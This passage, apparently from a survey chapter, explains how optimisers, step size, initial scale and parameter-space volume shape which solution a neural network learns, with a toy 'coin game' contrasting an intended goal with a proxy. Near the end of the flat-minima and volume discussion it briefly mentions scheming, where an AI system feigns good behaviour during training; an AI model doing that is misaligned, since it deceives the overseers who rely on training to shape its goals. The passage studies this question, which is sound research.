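Gradient flow approximates gradient descent well only if the step size η is small enough for the curvature. For the loss ½Sx², whose sharpness is S, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. The oscillation dies out at a sharpness of 190, where the factor is −0.9, but at 210 the factor is −1.1 and the magnitude of x grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

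Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness while training networks on all the data at every step. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and they call this progressive sharpening. In one run at η = 0.01, it reached 2/η = 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature. The loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η while the loss fell unevenly over the rest of training. They named this regime the edge of stability and found it in many architectures, including networks with batch normalisation and a small transformer.

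Smaller steps would avoid the oscillation, but training would take many more of them. When training closely followed gradient flow in VGG, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Stable training would have needed step sizes below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the network finished in 329 steps with a step size of η = 0.16.

The explanation lies in the third derivatives of the loss. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w along the steepest direction u, and x is their current distance from w. The gradient they encounter is approximately

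∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term changes sign with x and averages out, but the last term always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged over the oscillations to obtain a smooth path, the central flow. When one direction is unstable,

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so the equation has no free constant to fit. In their experiments, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent over long periods, while gradient flow drifted away once the threshold was reached. The derivation is informal and assumes that every step uses all the data. Why sharpness rises in the first place remains unexplained, although *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports conditions under which it does, which involve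 the initial sharpness and the effective learning rate.

Large steps also change where training ends in the two-weight example. At η = 0.5 the threshold 2/η is 4, so the minimum at (2.06, 0.49), with a sharpness of about 4.5, is too sharp for gradient descent to settle there. When training starts from (2.06, 0.5), the product ab oscillates around 1, and the error grows to about 0.4. Each oscillation reduces a² − b², which gradient flow would conserve. The weights settle near (1.79, 0.56), where the sharpness is about 3.5. Networks usually end closer to the threshold than this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function for which training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, and analysed that training rigorously.

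This shift does not affect behaviour in the two-weight example. But deep networks at minima of different sharpness can compute different functions, so the step size may influence which rule training reaches. Controlled experiments address the separate question of whether flatter minima generalise better.

### Step size in language models

Language models train on a small sample of the data at each step and usually with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian after dividing out the optimiser's own scaling of each weight. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give its stability threshold as

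(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ controls momentum. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, this is about 38/η, and weight decay makes little difference.

Computing the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of compute, so Kalra and colleagues instead found the smallest step along the current update that would increase the loss, and divided 2 by it. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, this measure fell early in training. It then rose through the rest of pretraining, which used four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and through a further stage on 50 billion. The stability threshold also rose, because the learning rate fell over the same period. The measurement therefore shows sharpening at this scale, but not that the model trained at the edge of stability.

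In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether GPT-style models with 43 to 787 million parameters train at the edge of stability. At each saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and added just enough upward curvature to cancel any negative eigenvalues. They then simulated training on the resulting function at different learning rates. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

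Across more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, the models were often, but not always, near this edge. With small batches, the simulation could remain stable at every learning rate tested. After a large enough cut in the learning rate, training left the edge and did not return during the run. At very high learning rates, the models trained far beyond the edge and ended with a worse loss.

Negative eigenvalues persisted throughout pretraining but were usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. These checkpoints are therefore not local minima, and theorems about which minimum training reaches do not directly describe them.

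The step size can also affect what a model retains when developers train it further. Kalra and colleagues continued training OLMo-2 on different mixtures of mathematical and general text. Accuracy on a mathematics test was usually highest with mostly mathematical data and steps large enough to raise the original pretraining loss. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test held up best with smaller steps and more general text.

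### Fixed features and the starting scale

If training moves the weights only slightly from θ₀, the output is close to

f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This model is linear in the weights and treats the gradients ∇f(x, θ₀) as fixed features. With the squared loss, training is a least-squares problem, so gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to the initial weights. The inner products of these gradients for all pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. If the weights are scaled suitably, the kernel stays constant during training as width goes to infinity. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) notes that the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the outputs is then zero.

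Large starting weights can produce the same effect even in a network that isn't very wide. In the two-weight example, the kernel for input 1 is a² + b². Starting from (0.1, 0.1), it grows from 0.02 to 2, so by this measure the features change a hundredfold. Starting from (10, 0), it rises only from 100 to 100.02, because the network can fit the example by moving b from 0 to about 0.1. The diagonal networks of Woodworth and colleagues also shift from changing their features to keeping a nearly fixed kernel as their starting weights increase.

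A network's features generally change during training. In the infinite-width limit the Hessian barely changes, which would rule out the rise in sharpness that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured in VGG. They did see less sharpening in wider networks, so the limit captures a trend in real networks. Fort and colleagues (2020), cited by Lucas and colleagues, found that the kernel changes quickly early in training and much more slowly later. They also found that full networks had an advantage over their linear approximations. A linear approximation may therefore describe late training reasonably well, but it leaves out the period when the features form.

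### Text that no model can fit exactly

The results on margins and smallest-norm solutions assume that training can bring the loss to zero. Language-model pretraining usually makes only one or a few passes through most of its text, and its loss stays well above zero. More training could not remove all of the loss on new text, because different words can follow the same passage. If two continuations are equally likely, the lowest average loss a model can reach is ln 2, or about 0.69, by giving each a probability of one half.

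Unpredictable targets also change how long the starting weights matter. In the four-cue task, the first three inputs signal the intended goal and the fourth, larger input signals a proxy. If 10 per cent of the training labels are wrong at random, the logistic loss is lowest when the model gives the usual label a probability of 0.9. Its output on the training input (1, 1, 1, 2) therefore stops growing at ln 9, or about 2.2. Many combinations of weights give this output.

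Starting from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0), gradient descent ends at about (0.43, 0.43, 0.43, 0.46). The test score is 0.37, so the model permanently follows the intended goal. Without the wrong labels, it would eventually switch to the proxy. Starting from zero, it follows the proxy with or without the wrong labels. Wrong labels therefore do not settle which rule the model learns when two cues always agree, but they make the limit of training depend on the starting weights, which it otherwise would not.

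### Weight decay, normalisation and adaptive steps

Weight decay can remove this dependence. In the two-weight example, gradient flow with decay strength γ makes a² − b² shrink as e^(−2γt). From (2, 0), the weights still move quickly towards (2.06, 0.49) first, then drift along the curve of near-minima towards a = b = √(1 − γ). In the coin game's scoring program, the final weights no longer depend on the start at all, because the penalty leaves only one solution.

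How much this matters depends on how long training lasts. With AdamW, a decay strength of 0.1 (the value Cai and colleagues used) and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that receives no gradient takes about 23,000 steps to halve. After a shorter run, the starting weights can therefore still have much of their influence.

If a layer normalises a neuron's activity, doubling all the weights into that neuron leaves its output essentially unchanged, halves the gradient and divides the curvature by four. Lyu and Li's theorem assumes that scaling up the weights also scales up the output, so it does not directly cover these weights. A penalty on their size does not favour one function over another, because the network can compute the same functions with smaller weights. Weight decay still affects the path of training, because it shrinks the weights and so makes each step larger relative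 to them. Transformers use a related method that normalises across neurons within each example.

Adaptive optimisers have two separate biases. Adam's scaling of individual weights can change which cue dominates, as in the four-cue task. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found a second bias in RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp's oscillations steer training towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. A prediction based only on the scaling of each weight would leave out this second bias.

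The assumptions fail to different degrees, and most of the results remain useful in some part of training:

| Assumption | Result that needs it | What large networks do | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hessian behaves like a random matrix | Poor critical points are almost all saddles | Most measured eigenvalues lie near zero, with a few large outliers | Theorems about random functions, but not a reliable link to networks |
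| Very small steps | Conservation laws and exact end points of gradient flow | Often train at the edge of stability | Gradient flow tracks many networks until they reach the edge; central flows can follow full-batch training after that |
| Fixed features | Training reaches the nearest fit in a linear model | Features change, especially early | An approximation for very wide networks, large starting weights or late training |
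| Zero training loss | Widest margin or smallest norm | Pretraining stops well above zero | The optimiser can still choose among rules that the data do not separate |
| No weight decay | Lasting influence of the starting weights under the squared loss | Often use AdamW | Some influence in runs too short for decay to erase it |
| Output grows with the weights | Lyu and Li's result on stationary directions | Normalisation removes the effect of scale in many layers | The result for networks without normalisation or biases |
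| Plain gradient descent | Preference for strong cues over many weak ones | Mostly use Adam-like methods, sometimes Muon | The method of analysis, repeated for each optimiser |
| Very small starting weights | Separate learning stages and sparse solutions | Usually start at larger scales | Stronger patterns can still come first, with more overlap |

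## Controlled experiments: does the path of training or the set of solutions decide?

Practical training violates many of the assumptions in the theorems about where training ends up, so experimenters have also studied selection directly. They fit the same data in different ways and compare the resulting networks to find out why trained networks usually generalise well when many other weight settings fit the same data but generalise badly.

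One explanation is that the optimiser steers training towards particular solutions, as gradient descent and sign descent did in the four-cue task. Another is that solutions that generalise well fill far more of parameter space than those that don't, so almost any method that fits the data will find one. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) argued for this second view, which researchers now call the volume hypothesis.

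Volume here means probability under some fixed distribution over the weights. The hypothesis is that if we draw all the weights at random from this distribution and keep only the draws that fit the training data, most of those will generalise well.

A small calculation shows how volume can favour simple functions. If a model multiplies its input by a single weight drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, that weight is within 0.1 of zero in 10 per cent of draws. If it multiplies the input by the product of two such weights, the product is within 0.1 of zero in 33 per cent of draws. The output of the two-layer model therefore barely depends on the input about three times as often, even without training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues make the general point that networks with random weights do not compute random functions.

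### Fitting networks without gradients

The simplest test of the volume hypothesis is guess and check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues used it to fit LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, to two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, drawing weights between −1 and 1. With few training examples, guess and check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

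They also showed that bad solutions exist. When they altered the loss to reward mistakes on five test examples, SGD found small networks that fitted 11 training examples but got those five wrong. Ordinary training did not end at such solutions.

Guess and check only works for a handful of examples. A random labelling of n examples in two classes is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in four billion for 32. Random networks do not match these odds exactly, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with n. The method therefore can't fit the 60,000 training images of MNIST, let alone the text that a language model learns from.

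Experiments on larger networks have to change the optimiser less drastically. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 13 methods of training the image classifier VGG13, including one that chooses its update direction by solving least-squares problems. All 13 produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model. This rules out explanations that depend on the details of SGD, but the methods all improve the weights step by step from a starting point, so they could share a bias that guess and check lacks.

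According to Peleg and Hein, Geiping and colleagues (2022) showed that full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise, can perform about as well as SGD when explicit regularisation is added. Minibatch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation. This result does not show that volume is sufficient, because full-batch training keeps every bias that comes from following the gradient, and the added regularisation also favours some solutions over others.

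### A fairer comparison with SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found that the choice of starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Starting weights between −1 and 1 make a LeNet's outputs large. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero, so SGD nearly stops, even if some examples are barely on the right side of the boundary. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying a layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

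They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, and every network classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 perfectly. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With the smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess and check stayed about the same.

Networks as good as those from SGD must therefore be uncommon among the networks that fit these 16 images. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by starting SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but further training improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them. The logistic loss favours wide margins, so SGD keeps updating a network that already fits the training images, whereas guess and check stops there.

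Chiang and colleagues compared networks at equal loss after normalising their outputs, because enlarging the weights of a correct classifier lowers its loss. Peleg and Hein argue that the choice of normalisation affected the result. Dividing the outputs by the sizes of the weight matrices made guess and check look better in wider networks, while dividing by the steepest slope of the output on the data made it look worse. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

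### Width and depth

Changing the size of the network helps separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture. If a change affects SGD but not guess and check, the optimiser must be involved. If it affects both in the same way, the architecture is the more likely cause.

Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks. The tasks were to distinguish 0s from 7s, with up to 32 training images, and photographs of birds from photographs of ships, with up to 24. With each method, they collected 100 networks that fit each training set, and they repeated the experiment with four different sets.

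SGD generalised better in wider networks, but width hardly affected how well guess and check generalised or how likely a random network was to fit the data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. The narrow networks also had good solutions, since SGD found them when it had 400 training examples, but it found worse ones when it had few.

Adding layers had the opposite effect. Guess and check always did worse in deeper networks, and SGD did worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

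*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough for proofs, in which a product of matrices must reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. Suppose we know that three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1. If the matrix has rank one, the fourth entry is also 1. A product of a column and a row has rank one, so if it fits the three known entries, its fourth entry must be correct. In a wider factorisation, each entry is a sum of many random terms. As the width grows, the entries behave more like independent random numbers, so the three known entries give almost no information about the fourth.

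They proved that guess and check gets worse with width in such models, both linear ones and those with certain nonlinearities such as tanh, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights generalises well here, so the new result gives the first proven case in which guess and check is inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that, for linear networks with suitably normalised weights, guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. A likely reason is that a product of many random matrices, once rescaled, is close to rank one. The architecture itself then favours the kind of solution the task needs, which it did not do for Peleg and Hein's images.

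Random solutions can also generalise well in deep ReLU networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are a uniformly random draw from all those, within fixed limits, that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely reproduces the target, the random network is wrong on a fraction of new inputs that is at most about

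wdWD / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

This is because the large network can contain the small one in many ways. Only about wW of the W² weights in each layer lead into the neurons that form the small network, and only those need particular values. The remaining weights can take almost any value, because the neurons they feed don't affect the output. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the bound starts to be useful at around 300,000 examples, although the network has about nine million weights.

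This does not contradict the result of Alexander and colleagues. For a fixed number of examples, the bound weakens as W grows and eventually guarantees nothing. It also covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. In the coin game, a small network that goes right and one that goes to the coin fit the training data equally well, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other.

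### When training amounts to random sampling

Mingard and colleagues (2021) compared SGD with Bayesian sampling, which draws weights in proportion to their prior probability and to how well they explain the data. If only perfect fits count, this sampling is the same as guess and check. Peleg and Hein summarise the paper as concluding that SGD behaves roughly like such a sampler, so the optimiser is not the main source of inductive bias. They object that the paper's approximation requires infinitely wide networks.

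The coin game's scoring program shows why width matters. It fits the data when cu + v = 1. With c = 3, if we draw u and v from a standard normal distribution and keep only the draws that fit, a move that only leads right scores 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95. About a third of the draws we keep give more weight to the coin than to going right.

Gradient descent from the same random starts moves each one straight to the nearest point on the line of fits. This doesn't change its position along the line, so the end points have exactly the same distribution as the guess-and-check draws. In this model, the optimiser adds no bias beyond that of the starting distribution.

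The argument applies only to models that are linear in their weights and whose starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution. Very wide networks nearly meet these conditions. Ordinary networks learn new features, so the two distributions can differ, as they did for Peleg and Hein's LeNets.

### Volume in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes the idea of volume precise for Bayesian learners by measuring how much of parameter space has close to the lowest possible loss. If the loss is shaped like a bowl in d dimensions, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^(d/2). If the minimum is a curve or surface, or if several of these cross, the volume shrinks more slowly. The exponent is called the learning coefficient, λ, and a smaller λ means nearly optimal settings are more plentiful.

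Levine illustrates this with the loss a²b², which is twice the loss of the two-weight network when its target is 0 instead of 1. The minima form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. On the square from −1 to 1, the settings with a loss below 0.000001 cover an area of about 0.03. For the bowl a² + b², they cover about 0.000003, one ten-thousandth as much. The learning coefficient is ½ for a²b² and 1 for the bowl. The crossing also adds a logarithmic factor, which enlarges the area further.

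A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the weights and multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that this setting gives to the data. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total after this multiplication, so regions with low free energy hold most of the probability. For n examples it is approximately

nS + λ log n,

where S is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region. The first term measures fit. The second arises because n examples cannot separate settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of those settings is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n.

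The balance between the two terms changes as data accumulate. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher per example than a more accurate one, but a λ that is lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the accurate solution's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 units relative to the simple one, but its greater complexity raises it by about 35, so the simple solution has nearly all the probability. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 46, and the accurate solution has nearly all of it. The switch happens at about 4,200 examples. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares this to a phase transition in physics, where a material changes suddenly from one state to another.

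If two solutions fit equally well, their relative odds depend only on λ, the learning coefficient. If their λ values differ by 5, the odds favour the solution with the smaller λ by n⁵ to 1, or 10²⁰ to 1 for 10,000 examples. In this theory, a simple solution is one with a small λ, which may not be what a person would call a simple rule. Levine notes that the theory gives no reason to expect the favoured solution to be the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that fits equally well. In the coin game's scoring program, λ is ½ all along the line of fits, so it does not distinguish "go right" from "go to the coin".

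#### The gap between Bayesian learning and SGD

Watanabe's theorem describes a distribution over all settings of the weights, while a training run follows a single path from its starting point. In the two-weight example with target 1, a Bayesian learner spreads its probability along the whole curve ab = 1. Gradient flow from (2, 0) always ends at (2.06, 0.49), however much volume lies elsewhere.

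Gradient descent with added random noise of the right strength samples from the Bayesian distribution if it runs long enough. SGD's own noise does not have this effect, because it comes from differences between examples and disappears when the network fits every example exactly. SGD then stays at that solution instead of exploring others. Hoogland accepts that a Bayesian model does not fully describe SGD, and proposes testing the model's predictions on networks trained with SGD.

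Researchers can estimate λ near a trained solution by running noisy gradient descent around it and measuring how much the loss rises. In small networks, the estimate jumps at certain moments in training, apparently when the network forms a new internal structure. Degeneracy therefore changes along with learning, but these measurements do not show that it caused the network to learn one solution rather than another.

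Levine proposes building the connection first in deep linear networks, because theorists can already calculate the saddles these networks pass. The definition of λ does not apply at a saddle, since the loss nearby can be lower than at the saddle. The open problem is to find a suitable replacement and prove or refute that it rises from one saddle to the next as the loss falls.

### Same loss, different networks

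Another way to study the optimiser's effect is to compare trained networks that have the same loss. If they compute different things, the loss did not determine the result. One example was the linear networks trained with SGD or a simplified version of Muon to pass numbers between different sources and outputs. Experimenters have since found similar differences on practical tasks.

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times, and tested them on 564,795 new observations. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in average error.

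The difference between two networks' functions was measured as the typical distance between their predictions on the same observations. Different random seeds also produce different networks, so the baseline was the distance between repeated runs of a single optimiser. For the fully connected networks, the distance was 0.040 between two runs of Adam, 0.012 between two runs of Muon, and 0.054 between a run of Adam and a run of Muon. For transformers, the distance between runs of different optimisers was only slightly larger than the distance between repeated runs of the same one.

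A stricter test used the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order for two optimisers. In every comparison but one of the 12, Adam against Muon on transformers, the resulting networks lay 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than networks from repeated runs of either optimiser. Predictions differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, although error sizes differed by less than 0.7 per cent.

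The optimiser also affected which past days the forecasts relied on. Recurrent models trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon also made considerable use of earlier days. Portfolios built from the forecasts had similar returns for their risk but differed by up to 58 per cent in how much trading they required.

Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination, so the experiment compares whole training recipes, not just update rules. The task is also unusually noisy, and a simple linear model had a lower error than any of the networks. When little of the outcome is predictable, many functions score about equally well, so the optimiser can have more influence on which one the network learns.

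#### Language models with equal pretraining loss

Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models with equal pretraining loss can perform differently on downstream tasks, the tasks developers use them for after pretraining. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, tried to produce such a difference deliberately. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and training minimises the average loss across them. A model can reach the same average loss at a point near a minimum for each source, or at a compromise between minima that are far apart.

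They prove in a simple setting that the first kind of solution does better on new tasks. Suppose each source has a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, the minima of the sources are scattered with variance σ², and the new task comes from the same distribution as the K training sources. The expected loss on the new task then exceeds the training loss by aσ²/K. This gap is 0.5 for two sources with a = σ² = 1, and zero if the minima coincide.

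The Nexus optimiser takes several small steps of equal length, each on one randomly chosen data source, then passes the total movement to an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW as if it were a gradient. This favours weights at which the gradients of different sources point in similar directions. The experiments used models with 130 million to three billion parameters. On the largest, the pretraining loss was nearly the same as with the standard method, but the loss on text from outside the training distribution was 0.012 lower. Accuracy rose by 15 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test.

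These results show that pretraining loss does not determine what a language model can do, even at a scale where guess and check is impossible. They do not measure how much ordinary optimisers differ, because Chen and colleagues designed Nexus to favour one kind of solution. The results also concern only the model's abilities, and two models with different abilities could pursue the same goals.

Comparing training runs at equal loss also helps show whether an optimiser learns something different or has only got further in training. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared runs at matched loss instead of after the same number of epochs. The learning rate's effect on their measurements largely disappeared, but the effect of how strongly an Adam-like optimiser rescales each weight's update remained. These measurements describe how updates are spread over the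 network, so they are only indirect evidence about the function it learns.

### The dispute over flat minima

For a long time, the most popular explanation of which solutions SGD reaches was that it tends to find flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly, and that these generalise better. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Noise makes it hard for SGD to stay in a narrow minimum, and a flat minimum takes less information to describe because its weights need less precision. A minimum 100 times as sharp as another needs weights ten times as precise, or one more decimal digit each, to keep the loss within the same tolerance.

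Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017. As *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes, they used it to explain why small-batch SGD often reaches solutions that generalise better than those from large-batch SGD. Small batches give noisier gradients, which should push training out of sharp minima. The idea also led to practical methods such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that looks for flat regions to improve generalisation.

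Dinh and colleagues objected that networks computing the same function can differ in sharpness. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. In the two-weight example, this rescaling moves the network from the minimum at (1, 1) to the one at (10, 0.1) and raises the sharpness from 2 to about 100. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

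The objection does not rule out a correlation between sharpness and generalisation among the networks that training reaches. Gradient descent from small weights ends near (1, 1), not near (10, 0.1). We can also measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size, which gives the same value at both points. Only experiments can show whether any such measure predicts generalisation, and Peleg and Hein cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) as evidence that the answer is still unclear.

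Even if training finds flat minima, they may not correspond to the intended rule. In the version of the coin game's scoring program where u and v are each a product of two weights, let s be the score of a move that only leads right. With c = 3, the lowest possible sharpness for a given s between 0 and 1 is 2 + 4s, so the flattest minimum is pure "go to the coin", although gradient flow from small weights ends close to pure "go right". With c = ⅓, the lowest sharpness is 2 − 4s/3, so the flattest minimum is pure "go right". The flattest minimum uses the cue with the smaller numerical scale, whether or not the designer intended that cue to be used.

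The step size can also affect the rule in this example. With c = 3 and η = 0.4, the stability threshold 2/η is 5, so gradient descent can settle only where s is at most 0.75, whereas gradient flow ends at s = 0.993.

Chen and colleagues point out that a solution's performance on a new task depends on its distance from a minimum of that task's loss as well as on flatness. Near the minimum, the extra loss is half the squared distance multiplied by the curvature in that direction, so a flat solution can still do badly if it is far away.

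### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose and design optimisers for the solutions they produce, not just for their speed. They think the field has relied too much on intuition from convex problems, where all good optimisers reach the same loss and differ only in speed. They also argue that the optimiser limits what a network can learn in practice, because training may never reach some functions that the architecture can express.

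They illustrate this with experiments on forgetting, using Shampoo, an optimiser that resembles Adam but takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. A small network learned three versions of MNIST one after another, each with the pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier versions better than those trained with SGD or AdamW. They also used fewer dimensions to represent the images, even when all three optimisers began from the same weights. In another test, a network learned the ten digits two at a time. It forgot the earlier pairs much faster with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

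Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The proposal would be most useful for large pretrained models, because developers can no longer change their architecture but can still fine-tune them with a different optimiser. Researchers would need to know in advance which solutions an optimiser favours, and the comparisons of SGD, Adam and Muon on misleading cues show that this depends on the data.

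### What the experiments can separate

Each design isolates a different part of the training process:

| Design | What it can separate | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check against SGD (Chiang and colleagues; Peleg and Hein) | The volume of solutions from the effect of gradient training | What happens with large networks and datasets |
| Full-batch against minibatch training (Geiping and colleagues) | The effect of noise in the gradient | The effect of following the gradient at all |
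| Different optimisers from the same start (Cortesi and colleagues) | The training recipe from random starting weights and data order | How much volume each solution has |
| Different optimisers at equal pretraining loss (Chen and colleagues) | Downstream ability from training loss | How far standard optimisers differ |
| Estimates of λ in trained networks | More degenerate solutions from less degenerate ones | Whether degeneracy caused the selection |

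The two hypotheses are compatible. Guess and check finds a solution with probability proportional to the volume of parameter space the solution fills, while gradient training finds it with probability proportional to the volume of starting points that lead to it. These probabilities are equal in the linear scoring program, but in other models they can differ a little or a lot, so a solution that fills little of the space can still be the end point of many training runs.

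Peleg and Hein's figures roughly show how much SGD contributes in one small task. With 16 training images, guess and check achieved about 70 per cent of SGD's improvement over chance, which is 50 per cent accuracy. That share of the improvement is due to the data and architecture, and the rest to SGD. The split would be different for other networks, and changing the width alone alters it.

Accuracy on familiar kinds of data is the wrong measure of what a network learns to pursue. Peleg and Hein's test images came from the same source as their training images, so a network following a proxy could have scored as well as one following the intended rule. Arguments about scheming, in which an AI system feigns good behaviour during training, sometimes rely on the volume of different solutions, but these experiments do not show whether randomly drawn networks would follow the same proxies as trained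 ones. Testing that requires data on which the possible rules give different answers.

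## Controlled experiments: which rule or goal is learned when several fit

Experimenters test which of several rules a network has learned by training it on data where the rules agree and then evaluating it on data where they disagree. What they can conclude about training dynamics depends on whether they varied the data, the architecture, the random seed, the order of training or the optimiser between runs.

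### A digit and a photograph

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a task in which every image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. Images in one class combine a 0 with a car, and images in the other combine a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, so the training data do not determine which half a network should use.

To see which half a trained network uses, experimenters replace either the digits or the photographs in the test images with random ones. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated this test. Accuracy fell to about 48 per cent with random digits, no better than guessing, but stayed at about 99.9 per cent with random photographs. The paper's proposed regulariser made almost no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026)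 reports that the original experiments also found no network that used the photograph, even with larger networks, standard regularisation, ensembles or adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes).

It is hard to say how much simpler a digit is than a photograph, so *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* also uses artificial inputs. It measures a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The simplest feature separates them with one threshold. In a more complex feature, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands.

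In the first artificial dataset, one feature needed a single threshold and several others had five bands. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simplest feature alone. When the experimenters randomised that feature, the AUC (the probability that a network ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other) fell to 0.5, which is chance. It stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all the others. In the second dataset, the simplest feature had five bands and the others had seven, and the networks relied entirely on the five-band feature. The networks could therefore learn five-band features, and ignored them in the first dataset only because a simpler feature was available.

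These results held across architectures and optimisers, so they show a strong inductive bias with little path dependence. They do not show whether gradient training is responsible, because rules with fewer bands may also take up more of parameter space. Vasudeva and colleagues, however, found that networks trained with Adam relied on the digit less than those trained with SGD. In their version of the task, the digit sometimes indicated the wrong label, so learning something else could lower the loss.

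### How one cue can starve another

Gradient starvation is the most direct explanation of this behaviour in terms of training dynamics. Once one cue fits the training examples, little error remains, so the gradient for every other cue becomes small. Under the logistic loss, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor falls from 0.5 at the start, when m = 0, to 0.018 when m = 4. It scales the gradient for every cue in the example, whichever cue raised the margin.

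In the coin game's scoring program, the output for a good move is cu + v, where u is the weight on going right, v is the weight on going to the coin, and c is the scale of the direction cue relative to the coin cue. Suppose training uses the logistic loss, starts with both weights at zero and stops when the output reaches 4. The coin cue then contributes 4/(c² + 1) to the output. This is 4 if the program has no information about direction, 2 if the two cues have the same scale, and 0.4 if the direction cue is three times as large, even though the coin predicts the target equally well in all three cases.

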